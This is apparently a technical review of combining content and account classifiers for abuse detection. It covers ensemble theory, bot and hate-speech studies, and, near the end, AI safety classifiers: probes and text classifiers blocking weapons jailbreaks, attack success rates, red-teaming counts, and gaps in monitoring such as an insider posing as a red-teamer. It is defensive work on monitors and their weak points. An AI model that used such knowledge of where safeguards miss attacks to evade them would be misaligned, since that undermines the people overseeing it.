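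The left side is the ensemble's squared error. The first term on the right is the members' average squared error, and the second, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the *ambiguity*, measures how much the members disagree. Since the ambiguity can't be negative, the ensemble's squared error is never larger than the members' average.

An ensemble can easily be worse than its best member. Suppose a request is harmful ($y = 1$), and the content classifier gives it a probability of 0.9 while the account score gives it 0.3. Their equal-weight average is 0.6. The members' squared errors are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25. The ambiguity, which is the members' average squared distance from the ensemble's prediction, is 0.09, so the ensemble's squared error is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. This is lower than the members' average error but 16 times the content classifier's error.

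When two classifiers' errors are uncorrelated and average zero over many cases, the equal-weight average of their scores has a lower mean squared error than the better classifier only if the worse one's error is less than three times the better one's. Krogh and Vedelsby note that a classifier can be so inaccurate, or so correlated with the others, that its best weight is zero.

The disagreement term in the decomposition can be measured without labels. This is less useful for rare harms, because nearly all the disagreement in live traffic is about harmless cases. Squared error is also a poor substitute for precision at high recall. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) notes that the decomposition extends to a family of other error measures, including the logarithmic score that forecasters use. Precision at fixed recall isn't in that family.

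More recent theory also compares the combination with its average member. *When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studies majority votes using the ratio of the members' disagreement rate to their average error rate. In a two-class problem, the share of the average error that voting removes is at most this ratio and at least the ratio minus 1. If members err on 10% of cases and disagree on 4%, voting can remove at most 40% of the error, leaving an error rate of at least 6%. The proof requires a mild condition that rules out ensembles in which wrong majorities are unusually common. In the paper's experiments, voting helped decision trees much more than neural networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly.

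These bounds apply only loosely to a content score and an account score, because two classifiers can't form a majority when they disagree. The error rate is also uninformative when harm is rare. If 0.1% of cases are harmful, a classifier that flags nothing has an error rate of 0.1%.

*Strength-Parity Ensembling with Parameter-Isolated Experts for Multi-Task Affect Recognition* (Bui, Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) proposes a practical rule for plain averages, which is that a new member should be about as accurate as the existing ones and make different predictions. The bell-curve model gives a threshold for "about as accurate". An equal average beats the better score only if $d_2/d_1$ exceeds $\sqrt{2(1+r)} - 1$.

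| Correlation $r$ | Strength the second score needs, as a share of the first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41% |
| 0.2 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.8 | 90% |

In their work on recognizing emotions in faces, Bui and colleagues fully retrained one model in different ways. The resulting versions' predictions had a correlation of 0.98, so averaging them was pointless. They also made a version by retraining only a small set of added parameters, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with those of a different base model. Adding that version to an ensemble of two raised the F1 score for expressions from 0.470 to 0.498, although with only 50 test videos the gain was within the noise.

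The rule is too strict for a weighted combination. The account score in the first example fails the rule because it has only 33% of the content score's strength, but it still improves precision when it has a third of the weight. Turkmen and colleagues show that the usual advice to avoid correlated errors is also too simple. In their analysis, a new model is more valuable when it has more information about the answer, and less valuable when its predictions overlap more with the other models' predictions. But its value also rises when its errors overlap more with theirs, because a known pattern of shared mistakes helps to correct them. The same effect produces the negative weight.

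### Stacking compared with picking the best model

Stacking can learn unequal weights, but this does not guarantee that it will beat the best single model. Džeroski and Ženko (2004) compared the two approaches in *Is Combining Classifiers with Stacking Better than Selecting the Best One?* According to the 2002 conference version, the leading stacking methods were at best about as good as using cross-validation to pick one model. A new stacking method, which combined the models' outputs using decision trees with linear formulas at their leaves, did clearly better.

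In a companion study, *Stacking with an Extended Set of Meta-level Attributes and MLR*, Ženko and Džeroski trained a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a naive Bayes classifier on 20 standard datasets. Their extended version of stacking also gave the model that combines their outputs measures of how certain each classifier was.

| Method | Average error | Datasets significantly better or worse than picking the best |
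|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | 11.98% | 7 better, 9 worse |
| Picking the best by cross-validation | 11.74% | – |
| Standard stacking | 11.44% | 4 better, 2 worse |
| Extended stacking | 11.27% | 7 better, 0 worse |

Standard stacking made no significant difference on 14 of the 20 datasets. On one of them, picking the best model gave an error of 8.5%, standard stacking 9.5% and extended stacking 6.4%, so the design of the second model mattered more than the decision to stack. Ženko and Džeroski warn that their significance test finds too many differences, because it treats overlapping rounds of cross-validation as independent.

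All three classifiers had the same inputs, so combining them left less room for improvement than combining a content score with an account score would. The study still gives good reason to doubt that stacking alone improves results. Voting among language models has a similar record. *RAL2M* (2026) reviews work in which voting often barely beats the strongest model, and sometimes does worse because several weaker, correlated models outvote the strongest one.

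### Why a fitted combination can lose

A combination that uses the true probabilities is at least as good as the content score alone, because it is the best rule based on both scores, and one of the possible rules ignores the account score. This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which *Combining several screening tests* (McIntosh and Pepe, 2002) applies to medical tests.

An operator has to estimate those probabilities from data and can get them wrong in several ways. In the examples above, bad weights do the most damage. An equal average, or a sum that ignores correlation, can lose more precision than perfect weighting would gain.

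Estimation error mostly hurts when there is little to gain from combining the scores. With separations of 3 and 1 and no correlation, the logistic model's true weights are 3 for content and 1 for the account, and any account weight between 0 and 2.25 improves on the content score alone. With 50 harmful cases, the fitted weight falls in that range nearly every time. At a correlation of 0.3, the true account weight is only 0.11 and the helpful range is 0 to 0.22. The standard error with 50 harmful cases is at least 0.15, so roughly half or more of such fits would do worse than the content score alone. The loss is small, though. An account weight of 0.4 lowers precision from 17.5% to about 17.2%.

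At $r = 0.9$, the standard error is 2.3 times as large as with uncorrelated scores. *Forecast combinations* describes the same instability in "optimal" weights for forecasts with highly correlated errors.

More data won't fix a formula of the wrong mathematical form. Bansal and Pepe simulated a pair of tests with a correlation of 0.95 among patients but only 0.1 among healthy people. A logistic model with an interaction term reached an AUC of 0.787 when trained on 1,000 people and 0.802 when trained on 100,000, while the best possible rule reached 0.898. The bell-curve formulas above have the same weakness because they assume the correlation is the same in both classes.

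Drift can also make a good combination worse than the best single classifier. Suppose abusers start buying old accounts, so that the account score no longer separates harmful from harmless cases at all. With the 3-to-1 weights still in place, precision at 90% recall falls from 23.3% to 13.4%, below the 17.5% of the content score alone. Refitting on recent data helps, but *Forecast combinations* warns that too short a window makes the weights noisy. For rare harms, a short window may contain only a few confirmed cases.

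### A check before building anything

An operator can estimate the likely gain in an afternoon from a labelled sample with both classifiers' scores for each case. Around 200 harmful cases and a few thousand harmless ones would be a good start. Some of the harmful cases must come from sources other than the content classifier, such as user reports or random audits, or the sample will contain almost none of the harmful cases that classifier misses.

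The first step is to convert both scores to log-odds and measure the separations $d_1$ and $d_2$. The next is to measure the correlation between the scores, separately for harmful and harmless cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly calculates the correlation between the errors of language models that act as judges, using a set with trusted labels. With 200 harmful cases, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.07.

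Measuring the correlation across both classes together is misleading, because any two useful scores both rise when a case is harmful. Suppose half the sample is harmful and two scores, with separations of 3 and 1, are uncorrelated within each class. Their overall correlation is still 0.37. An operator who compared that figure with $d_2/d_1$, which is 0.33, would wrongly discard the account score. The formula for $D^2$ should use the correlations within each class. If these differ widely, the formula is only a rough guide.

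Second, the operator can set the content classifier's threshold at a false-positive rate they could accept, list the harmful cases it misses, and count how many have account scores as high as the top 5% of harmless traffic. To judge that count, they can check how many harmless cases with similar content scores also have account scores that high.

That comparison is necessary because correlated scores can produce a large count even when combining them gives no gain. The table assumes 200 harmful cases and separations of 3 for the content classifier and 1 for the user-context classifier. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the content classifier misses 50 of the harmful cases.

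| | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.33$ |
|---|---|---|
| Missed harmful cases with account scores in the top 5% | 13 | 7 |
| Expected from 50 harmless cases with the same content scores | 2 or 3 | 7 |

In the right-hand column, the account score puts 7 of the 50 misses in the top 5%, well above the 2 or 3 expected by chance. But harmless requests with the same content scores land in the top 5% just as often, so raising the risk scores of all these accounts would add false alarms without improving precision. An operator who gets this result needs different account information, such as payment records or links between devices, before working on a better way to combine the scores.

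## Evidence from social media: text plus account features

Studies of social media come closest to the test an operator needs, because several score the same accounts or posts using text alone, account information alone, and both together. Most report AUC or F1, but a few also publish enough error counts to calculate precision and recall.

### Finding bots on Twitter

*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared three models on 2,432 Twitter accounts, of which 1,045 (43%) were bots (accounts run by software). The content model used 12 simple facts about the account's biography and one sample post, such as their length and the number of links and hashtags. The account model used 24 facts from the profile, including the account's age, posting rate, follower count and the digits in its user name. The combined model took all 36 facts as inputs (a feature-level combination)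 instead of combining the scores of the other two models.

Katyal measured AUC by cross-validation on all the accounts, then trained each model on 70% of them and counted its errors on the other 730 (314 bots and 416 people). Precision and recall in the table follow from those counts.

| Model | AUC | False alarms | Missed bots | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.830 | 54 | 101 | 79.8% | 67.8% |
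| Account | 0.977 | 14 | 37 | 95.2% | 88.2% |
| Both | 0.981 | 9 | 32 | 96.9% | 89.8% |

The account model and the combined model each flagged 291 accounts, so a review team would have had the same workload with either one but found five more bots with the combined model. If 1% of accounts were bots instead of 43%, the same error rates would give a precision of 21% for the account model and 30% for the combined one. That gain would be worthwhile, but it depends on a difference of five false alarms. Even if the combined model removed five false alarms and added none, all five changes would go the same way by chance about 6% of the time.

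On the 730 accounts, the combined model had an AUC of 0.9845 and the account model 0.9809. Katyal calls these AUCs "statistically indistinguishable" in the text of the paper, but Katyal's own test gave a p-value of 0.008, so the gain is probably real on these data, though tiny. In the bell-curve model from the previous section, two uncorrelated scores as strong as these would together reach an AUC of 0.989. A conditional correlation of about 0.2 would lower that to the observed 0.9845.

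Most of the gain came from accounts with few posts. In the quarter of test accounts with the fewest posts, adding content raised AUC from 0.957 to 0.966, while in the other three quarters it added 0.002 at most. This makes sense because the account model has less data on accounts that post little, but each quarter contains only about 180 accounts, so the differences are uncertain.

There are several reasons not to take 0.977 as typical of account scores:

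- The data date from 2017 and 2018, and 46% of the human accounts had Twitter's verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots. At that time the badge mostly marked public figures. Ordinary users would be harder to tell from bots, and since late 2022 anyone has been able to buy a badge.
- Reviewers labelled the accounts by looking at their profiles. The account model may partly be predicting what reviewers thought of a profile with few followers and no picture.
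- The content model counts links and capital letters but has no access to what the posts mean. A language model with a few hundred posts per account might do far better, and then the combination might too.
- Katyal is a single independent researcher and had no second labelled dataset. The only outside check was to score 100 unlabelled accounts and see whether the highest-scoring ones looked like bots.

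### When the bots disguise their posts

Katyal was mainly interested in what happens once bot operators use language models to write their posts. Two tests simulate this without using a language model.

The milder test edits the sample posts of bots so that they resemble human posts on the surface. It removes surplus links, hashtags and mentions, changes long runs of capitals to normal case, and collapses repeated exclamation marks. Editing every bot post lowered the content model's AUC from 0.842 to 0.785, but the combined model's F1 fell only slightly, from 93.2% to 92.7%.

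The harsher test replaces the bots' content features directly with values from human accounts, without changing the text. This table gives the F1 scores as the disguise gets stronger.

| Strength of disguise | Content | Account | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| 50% | 41.2% | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| 75% | 28.7% | 91.2% | 91.9% |
| 100% | 11.1% | 91.2% | 90.8% |

With the disguise at full strength, the content model's AUC was 0.466, about chance level, and the combined model did slightly worse than the account model on both F1 and AUC (0.978 compared with 0.981). The combined model was trained on undisguised posts, so it still treated human-looking text as evidence of a human.

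The loss is very small, however. Katyal reports F1 scores of 91.6% for the account model in the milder test and 91.2% in the harsher one, although neither disguise changes its inputs. That 0.4-point gap equals the one between 91.2% and 90.8%, so full disguise may simply have erased the benefit of combining. A model that relied more on content would have lost more, but the twelve most important features in this one all described the account.

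The account model's steady 91.2% is weak evidence that it is robust, because the tests altered only content. A fair test of the account model would have given some bots the age and followers of a bought account. Katyal acknowledges that old accounts are for sale and suggests looking for sudden changes in behaviour, but didn't test this.

### Combining detectors with users' reports

Another kind of account information comes from other users, who report accounts they suspect. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) used data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread political messages while avoiding an automatic detector. At the end of each day, participants listed the accounts they thought were bots.

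La Gatta and colleagues combined these reports with four automatic detectors. Two used behaviour and profile data, and the other two were language models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 24B. The researchers retrained all four on accounts from the experiment, with cross-validation.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' reports | 67.2% | 51.3% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, the best single detector | 70.9% | 79.3% | 74.9% |
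| Four detectors, weighted average | 83.1% | 67.5% | 74.5% |
| Detectors and reports, weighted average | 87.1% | 67.5% | 76.1% |
| Detectors and reports, "Meta Voting" | 74.1% | 74.6% | 80.1% as published |

The best of the paper's three ensembles of detectors had a slightly lower F1 score than Llama alone (74.5% compared with 74.9%), although the paper states that ensembles improve on individual detectors. That ensemble was more precise than Llama and more accurate than any single detector (77.7% compared with at most 71.9%), but it caught fewer bots than Llama. We can't tell which was better without knowing Llama's precision at the ensemble's recall of 67.5%.

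The headline result is an F1 of 80.1% for Meta Voting, which takes a vote within every possible subgroup of detectors and human reporters, then a vote across the subgroups. But F1 can't exceed the average of precision and recall, which is 74.4% here, even when the scores are averaged over several rounds of cross-validation. At least one of the three numbers is therefore wrong. If precision and recall are correct, Meta Voting was no better than Llama.

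The evidence for the weighted averages is stronger. Adding users' reports raised precision from 83.1% to 87.1% while recall stayed at 67.5%, although the baseline was an ensemble rather than a single detector. These rates are consistent with 54 bots caught in both cases and a drop from 11 false alarms to 8, so the whole improvement seems to be three accounts. La Gatta and colleagues also weighted each person's reports by their accuracy over the whole experiment, which requires the true labels of the accounts under test. They argue that a platform could keep such ratings from past audits. That's reasonable, but those ratings would fit new accounts less well, which could erase an improvement this small.

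Before retraining, the detectors agreed with the users' reports hardly more often than they would have by chance. This suggests that at least one of the two was barely working, although La Gatta and colleagues take it as a sign that people and machines complement each other. Two classifiers that can both identify bots should agree more often than they would by chance, even if their errors are unrelated, because both tend to flag the real bots. Most of the detectors were close to guessing before retraining. Users also left 228 of the 305 accounts unreported, including 38 bots.

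A poor detector can also get a fairly high F1 score here. The published rates imply that about half of the accounts in the test were bots, and one detector that labeled every account a bot scored 67.8%, well above the score for users' reports.

### Hate speech before 2025

Hate speech researchers have been combining user information with text for longer. *Tackling Online Abuse* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova, 2019) reviews the early results. Many of them come from one set of about 16,900 tweets that Waseem and Hovy labelled as racist, sexist or neither in 2016.

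Waseem and Hovy added the user's gender to a text classifier, and F1 rose from 73.89% to 73.93%. *The Effects of User Features on Twitter Hate Speech Detection* reported a larger gain, about 3 points, from adding follower and activity counts. The paper tested datasets in three languages and found slight improvements that varied by dataset. Information about the user's network helped most consistently.

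Author profiles produced the largest gains. One group mapped who followed whom among the users in the dataset and represented each user's position in that network as a list of numbers. Adding these numbers to the text raised F1 from 72.28% to 75.09% for racism and from 72.09% to 82.75% for sexism. On a Greek news site with 1.6 million moderated comments, adding a similar list learned for each user raised AUC from 0.792 to 0.807. The larger gains came from the much smaller dataset.

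These studies compare text alone with text plus user information, but they don't test user information alone. Founta, Chatzakou and colleagues tested all three in *A Unified Deep Learning Architecture for Abuse Detection* (2018). Their neural network has one branch for the words of a tweet and another for metadata, which join just before the final decision. On 6,091 tweets labelled for bullying and aggression, the network had an AUC of 0.92 with the words alone, 0.93 with the metadata alone and 0.96 with both.

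Their metadata include the tweet's sentiment and its hashtags, which are content by the definitions used here. Fortunately, the paper also reports each group of features separately, so the results can be sorted again:

| Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Content: words and tweet features | 0.930 |
| Account: user and network features | 0.915 |
| Everything | 0.961 |

This gain is much larger than in the bot study, as expected when the two scores are similarly strong. The result also depended on how Founta and colleagues trained the network. On the Waseem and Hovy tweets, training both branches at once gave an AUC of 0.93, no better than the text alone. The metadata branch learned faster and began to overfit while the text branch was still improving. Updating only one branch at a time raised the combined AUC to 0.96.

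The original annotators assigned the bullying labels to batches of tweets from one user, though, and Founta and colleagues gave every tweet the label of its batch. The 6,091 tweets come from only 891 users, or about seven each. Founta and colleagues describe ordinary ten-fold cross-validation and don't mention keeping a user's tweets together. If they didn't, nearly every test tweet had the same user and label as some tweets in the training data. An exact follower count nearly identifies a user, so the network could have predicted the label by memorizing which counts went with which labels.

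### How much of the gain is a weak text model?

Some of the benefit of user information disappears when the text classifier improves. In *To Target or Not to Target*, Verma, Chhaya and Vinay (2020) stacked three text classifiers on about 100,000 tweets, without any user data. The stack labelled 83% of tweets correctly, compared with 81% for the best single classifier. When they trained it on three categories (normal, abusive and hateful), accuracy was about 89%. They cite 84% for Founta's model, which used the same categories and included user and network features. The five-point lead is only rough, because the figures come from separate papers and probably different test tweets, but it's hard to argue from it that user data were essential.

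The choice of baseline has a similar effect in *Leveraging Intra-User and Inter-User Representation Learning for Automated Hate Speech Detection* (Qian, ElSherief and colleagues, 2018). Adding up to 400 of each author's other tweets raised a neural network's F1 from 70.3% to 76.0%. However, a simpler text classifier, based on short sequences of characters or words, already scored 73.9%. Measured against the best single classifier, an author's history adds 2.1 points instead of 5.7. With 1,000 test tweets, about a third of them hateful, a 2.1-point difference could easily be noise.

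### A few prolific authors

Qian and colleagues chose their test tweets at random from the Waseem and Hovy data, as most researchers did at the time. Arango and colleagues objected that this dataset can't support such conclusions because a few prolific users wrote most of its hateful tweets. According to *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), two users produced 65% of the hate speech in the dataset. A random split puts their tweets in both the training and test data.

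Any classifier can learn to recognise particular people instead of harmful behaviour, since even a text model can pick up a person's favourite words. The risk is greater with account features, which can identify the person directly. A model that seems to have linked a position in the follower network to sexism may only have learned to recognise one man's account. It would score very well on a test that includes his posts, but fail on other people who behave the same way.

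In *You Are What You Tweet*, Chaudhry and Lease (2020) gave a text classifier that Arango and colleagues had corrected a summary of each author's 20 most recent tweets. They ran every comparison twice, once with tweets split at random and once with all of each author's tweets in either the training set or the test set. The table shows F1 for the hateful class.

| Dataset | Random split, text only | Random split, with history | Split by author, text only | Split by author, with history |
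|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy (sexism) | 70.7% | 81.9% | 37.8% | 40.8% |
| Davidson and colleagues (hate) | 33.6% | 34.1% | 31.0% | 30.3% |
| Arango and colleagues' mixture (hate) | 76.4% | 79.8% | 68.5% | 69.8% |

On the Waseem and Hovy data, the gain from history shrank from 11.2 points to 3.0 once the training and test sets shared no authors. The score of the text classifier alone fell by almost half. On the second dataset, history added very little even before this change, partly because 28% of the tweets came from users with five or fewer recent tweets available. The third dataset mixes the first two and allows at most 250 tweets per user in each class, to limit the influence of prolific authors. On that dataset, the gain fell from 3.4 points to 1.3.

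The remaining 3.0-point gain is encouraging in that precision and recall both rose, from 59.2% to 63.7% and from 33.2% to 35.4% respectively. But the system still misses almost two-thirds of sexist tweets, which is far short of 90% recall. Chaudhry and Lease also used the 20 latest tweets on the account at the time of collection, so many were probably written after the tweet being judged and wouldn't be available to a live system.

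Chaudhry and Lease accept the criticism of the dataset but defend the use of history. They argue that haters are often repeat offenders, and that a platform that ignored this would discard evidence. They're right that the dataset's flaws are a separate issue from whether to use history. A platform will see the same people again, and its account score can legitimately use whatever the platform knew about them at the time. Splitting the data by author tests whether the classifier works on strangers, and splitting it by date tests whether it will work next month on a mixture of strangers and regulars. Most of the published gains come from random splits of tweets, which measure neither because they let a model use someone's later tweets to judge earlier ones.

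### Language models as moderators

Few tests from 2025 add an author's record to a language model's prompt, and the clearest one had discouraging results. *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments* (Krejca, Kietreiber and colleagues, 2025) used about a million comments from the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, whose moderators had removed 5.8% of them. The researchers summarized each user's record as the share of their comments that had stayed online. They gave this ratio to neural networks trained on the comments and to GPT-3.5 Turbo in its prompt.

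| Model | Without the user's ratio | With the user's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network, AUC | 0.772 | 0.808 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy | 62.6% | 63.1% |

Both versions of each model also received the article's title. The ratio helped the trained network, but the version with the ratio also had a more advanced design, which may account for some of the gain. GPT-3.5 hardly improved, and it failed to give a usable answer 158 times with the ratio in the prompt, compared with 63 times without it.

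A likely reason is that the prompt gave GPT-3.5 no information about what ratio was normal. On this site, an average of 94% of comments were still online. A user with 90% still online had therefore had 10% of their comments removed by moderators, compared with the usual 6%, even though 90% sounds high. A trained model learns this from the labels. GPT-3.5 was an old model by 2025, and a current one might do better, especially if the prompt included the average.

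Even the network's gain is modest at a realistic prevalence. Krejca and colleagues discarded most of the acceptable comments to make the two classes equal in size. On that balanced set, adding the ratio raised precision from 68.3% to 71.4% and recall from 69.3% to 72.3%. With 5.8% of comments deserving removal, the same error rates would give a precision of about 12% without the ratio and 13% with it.

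The gain might have been larger if the ratios used in training had been computed out of fold, so that each excluded the comment's own label. Under the published formula, a training comment counts towards its own author's ratio, but a test comment doesn't. If an author has only one training comment, the ratio reveals that comment's label, so the network could learn to rely on the ratio too much.

Other recent work gives the model more information about the content instead of the account. In *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025), which used 4,500 comments, adding a two-sentence description of the video being commented on raised recall by 12 points on average. However, *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites earlier studies in which generic context made little difference or hurt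 performance, and concludes that context has to be chosen carefully.

### The nearest thing to a fixed-recall result

*Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths, 2022) comes closest to reporting precision at fixed recall, though unintentionally. It used 39,811 Reddit comments that all contained a slur, about half of them meant as an insult. The classifier's input included the community each comment came from. This is not user context in the strict sense, because it describes where someone is speaking rather than their account, but it addresses the same difficulty, since identical words can be abuse in one community and friendly banter in another.

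BERT, a language model trained for the task, had 88.1% recall on insulting comments both with and without the community's name. Adding the name cut false alarms from 2,104 to 1,819, which raised precision from 89.6% to 90.9%. The improvement was greatest for slurs reclaimed by members of the targeted group, which BERT wrongly flagged 47.2% of the time without the name and 39.6% with it. F1, averaged over the two classes, rose by less than one point, so looking only at F1 makes it easy to miss the 14% drop in false alarms.

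Adding the community's name did not improve a logistic regression, which had an F1 of 80.0% with or without it. In that model, the name can only raise or lower the scores of all the community's comments together. BERT can learn that a word means something different in that community, which is the kind of interaction the security teachers needed.

### The results side by side

None of these studies was designed to report precision at fixed recall. In the table, "best single" means the best classifier reported without the added source. For most of the hate-speech studies, this classifier uses text alone, because user information was not tested by itself. In the newspaper study, the best classifiers without the user's ratio used the article's topic as well as its title, so the table's figures differ slightly from those given above. GPT-3.5 was never given both the topic and the ratio.

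| Study | Best single | Combined | Measure | Precision at fixed recall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katyal, bots | 0.977 (account) | 0.981 | AUC | No, but equal numbers of flags |
| La Gatta and colleagues, detectors only | 74.9% | 74.5% | F1 | No |
| La Gatta and colleagues, with users' reports | 74.9% | 76.1% | F1 | No |
| Mishra and colleagues' survey, gender | 73.89% | 73.93% | F1 | No |
| Mishra and colleagues' survey, author profiles, sexism | 72.09% | 82.75% | F1 | No |
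| Founta and colleagues, bullying | 0.930 (content) | 0.961 | AUC | No |
| Qian and colleagues, author's other tweets | 73.9% | 76.0% | F1 | No |
| Chaudhry and Lease, sexism, split by author | 37.8% | 40.8% | F1 | No |
| Krejca and colleagues, trained network | 0.777 | 0.809 | AUC | No |
| Krejca and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.5% | 63.1% | Accuracy | No |
| Kurrek and colleagues, community name | 88.6% | 89.3% | F1 | No, but recall stayed at 88.1% |

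## Evidence from AI services

No published study appears to have tested an ensemble of content and account classifiers on an AI service's traffic and compared it with its best single classifier at the same recall. For such a test, investigators would label a sample of real requests after examining both the text and the accounts. The operator would then choose thresholds that give the content score, the account score and their combination the same recall, and count the false alarms from each. The test of Magnet, the inventory of what each account has obtained, comes closest, but it used constructed scenarios and compared separate detectors instead of combining two scores.

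The available evidence is therefore indirect. Researchers have tested strong single classifiers and ensembles in which every member judges the same content. Reports also describe how Anthropic uses information about customers after a content classifier flags something.

### A review in which the sender explained most flags

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* illustrates how much context can matter. To check for misuse while the filters were off, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

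The source of the transcripts explained 95% of the flags. But the review found no harmful cases, so a rule that dismissed every flag would have done equally well, and the review can't show whether context improves precision at a given recall.

The case also shows the danger of trusting an account because of its role. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer. That person's transcripts would have been among the 378, most of which staff didn't read. Finding no misuse in 30 of them doesn't rule out misuse in almost one in ten.

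### A probe and a text classifier

The best evidence that two content classifiers can beat the stronger one comes from Anthropic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used two types:

- A *probe* applies a simple formula to the model's internal activity. As Claude Sonnet 4 processes each token, the probe multiplies the values in the model's layers by learned weights and adds them up to get a harm score.
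- A *text classifier* is a separate language model trained to judge the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues built the main one from Claude Haiku 4.5 and a smaller one from a model about a third of that size.

They set the threshold of every classifier and every pair so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. Then they ran them on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get weapons information. An attack succeeded if Claude gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer and the classifier didn't flag it. To combine two classifiers, they took a weighted average of their log-odds:

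$$z = \alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha) z_2$$

The paper plots most of the success rates and describes their order in words.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Smaller text classifier | Higher than the probe's |
| Probe | About 1.4% |
| Main text classifier | Slightly lower than the probe's |
| Both text classifiers | Modestly lower than either alone |
| Probe and main text classifier | Lowest, and substantially lower than either alone |

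Cunningham and colleagues explain the difference between the pairs using the Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two classifiers rank the same exchanges. This correlation was lower between the probe and the main text classifier than between the two text classifiers. This fits the theory of correlated scores, although the correlation isn't quite conditional because the exchanges included both failed and successful attacks. The probe was trained on another text classifier's scores, so its different errors probably come from its access to Claude's internal activity rather than from different training labels.

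The comparison fixes the refusal rate on ordinary conversations rather than recall, but it is still relevant to precision at fixed recall. If the pair catches more harm at the same false-positive rate, the operator can raise the pair's threshold until its recall matches the single classifier's. Raising the threshold cannot add false alarms, so the pair's precision would be at least as high.

Cunningham and colleagues chose $\alpha$ for each pair by minimizing the attack success rate on the test set, a flaw that favours the pairs. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 gives one of the members alone, so a pair tuned this way can hardly do worse than its best member, even if the other score is noise. This tuning could explain some or all of the modest gain from combining two text classifiers. The gain from the probe is more convincing because equal weights, which need no tuning, were already close to the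 best.

That gain still rests on a small number of cases. A success rate of 1.4% means about 100 exchanges out of 7,000, and the main text classifier missed slightly fewer. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, which an operator might not notice if it set the threshold on general chat logs. An operator that serves biologists would need to check the threshold on biologists' traffic too.

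Anthropic's production version, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses the probe and the text classifier as a cascade. The probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% to the text classifier. For those, the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the text classifier at 0.45. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

Red-teaming of the production system is weaker evidence for combining classifiers. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for an earlier cascade of two text classifiers. If both systems were equally vulnerable, testers would still have found one or none in the new system about half the time. The new system's clearer benefit was that it needed only about an eighth of the earlier cascade's computing power. A probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed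 the probe's inputs.

Google DeepMind tested a similar arrangement for cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues let a probe decide the clear cases and sent the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, and by this measure the cascade had a lower error than either classifier alone. But the error bars overlapped, so the improvement could be due to chance.

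Tested separately, the probe and Gemini each did better on a different kind of attack, which suggests why combining them might help. On a set of known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% of attacks and Gemini missed 8.7%. On attacks spread over several turns, the probe missed 26.3% and Gemini missed 13.5%. Kramár and colleagues also mention measures aimed at users as a complement to their classifiers, which all work from the prompt.

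### Is one point of F1 worth the cost?

Stacking improved results much less reliably in *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which combined several versions of one classifier. The classifier, SIREN, uses signals from all layers of a language model to judge whether a prompt or reply is harmful. Jiao and colleagues trained four versions on different open models and stacked them in every possible combination, with a small neural network as the second model.

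The best stack raised average F1 on seven public benchmarks from 86.7% to 87.7%. The table compares each of the 11 stacks with its strongest member. "Qwen" and "Llama" are families of open models, and the number after each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters.

| Stack | Best member | Stack's F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6, Qwen 4, Llama 1 | 86.7% | 87.7% | +1.0 |
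| Qwen 0.6, Llama 1 | 85.7% | 86.5% | +0.8 |
| All four | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.7 |
| Qwen 4, Llama 1 | 86.7% | 87.3% | +0.6 |
| Qwen 0.6, Qwen 4 | 86.7% | 87.0% | +0.3 |
| Qwen 4, Llama 1, Llama 8 | 86.7% | 86.5% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 0.6, Llama 1, Llama 8 | 86.3% | 86.1% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 0.6, Qwen 4, Llama 8 | 86.7% | 86.3% | −0.4 |
| Llama 1, Llama 8 | 86.3% | 85.8% | −0.5 |
| Qwen 0.6, Llama 8 | 86.3% | 85.2% | −1.1 |
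| Qwen 4, Llama 8 | 86.7% | 85.2% | −1.5 |

Six of the 11 stacks did worse than their best member, and the average difference was about zero. The headline one-point gain is the largest of 11 test results, so an operator who chose a stack in advance should expect a smaller gain.

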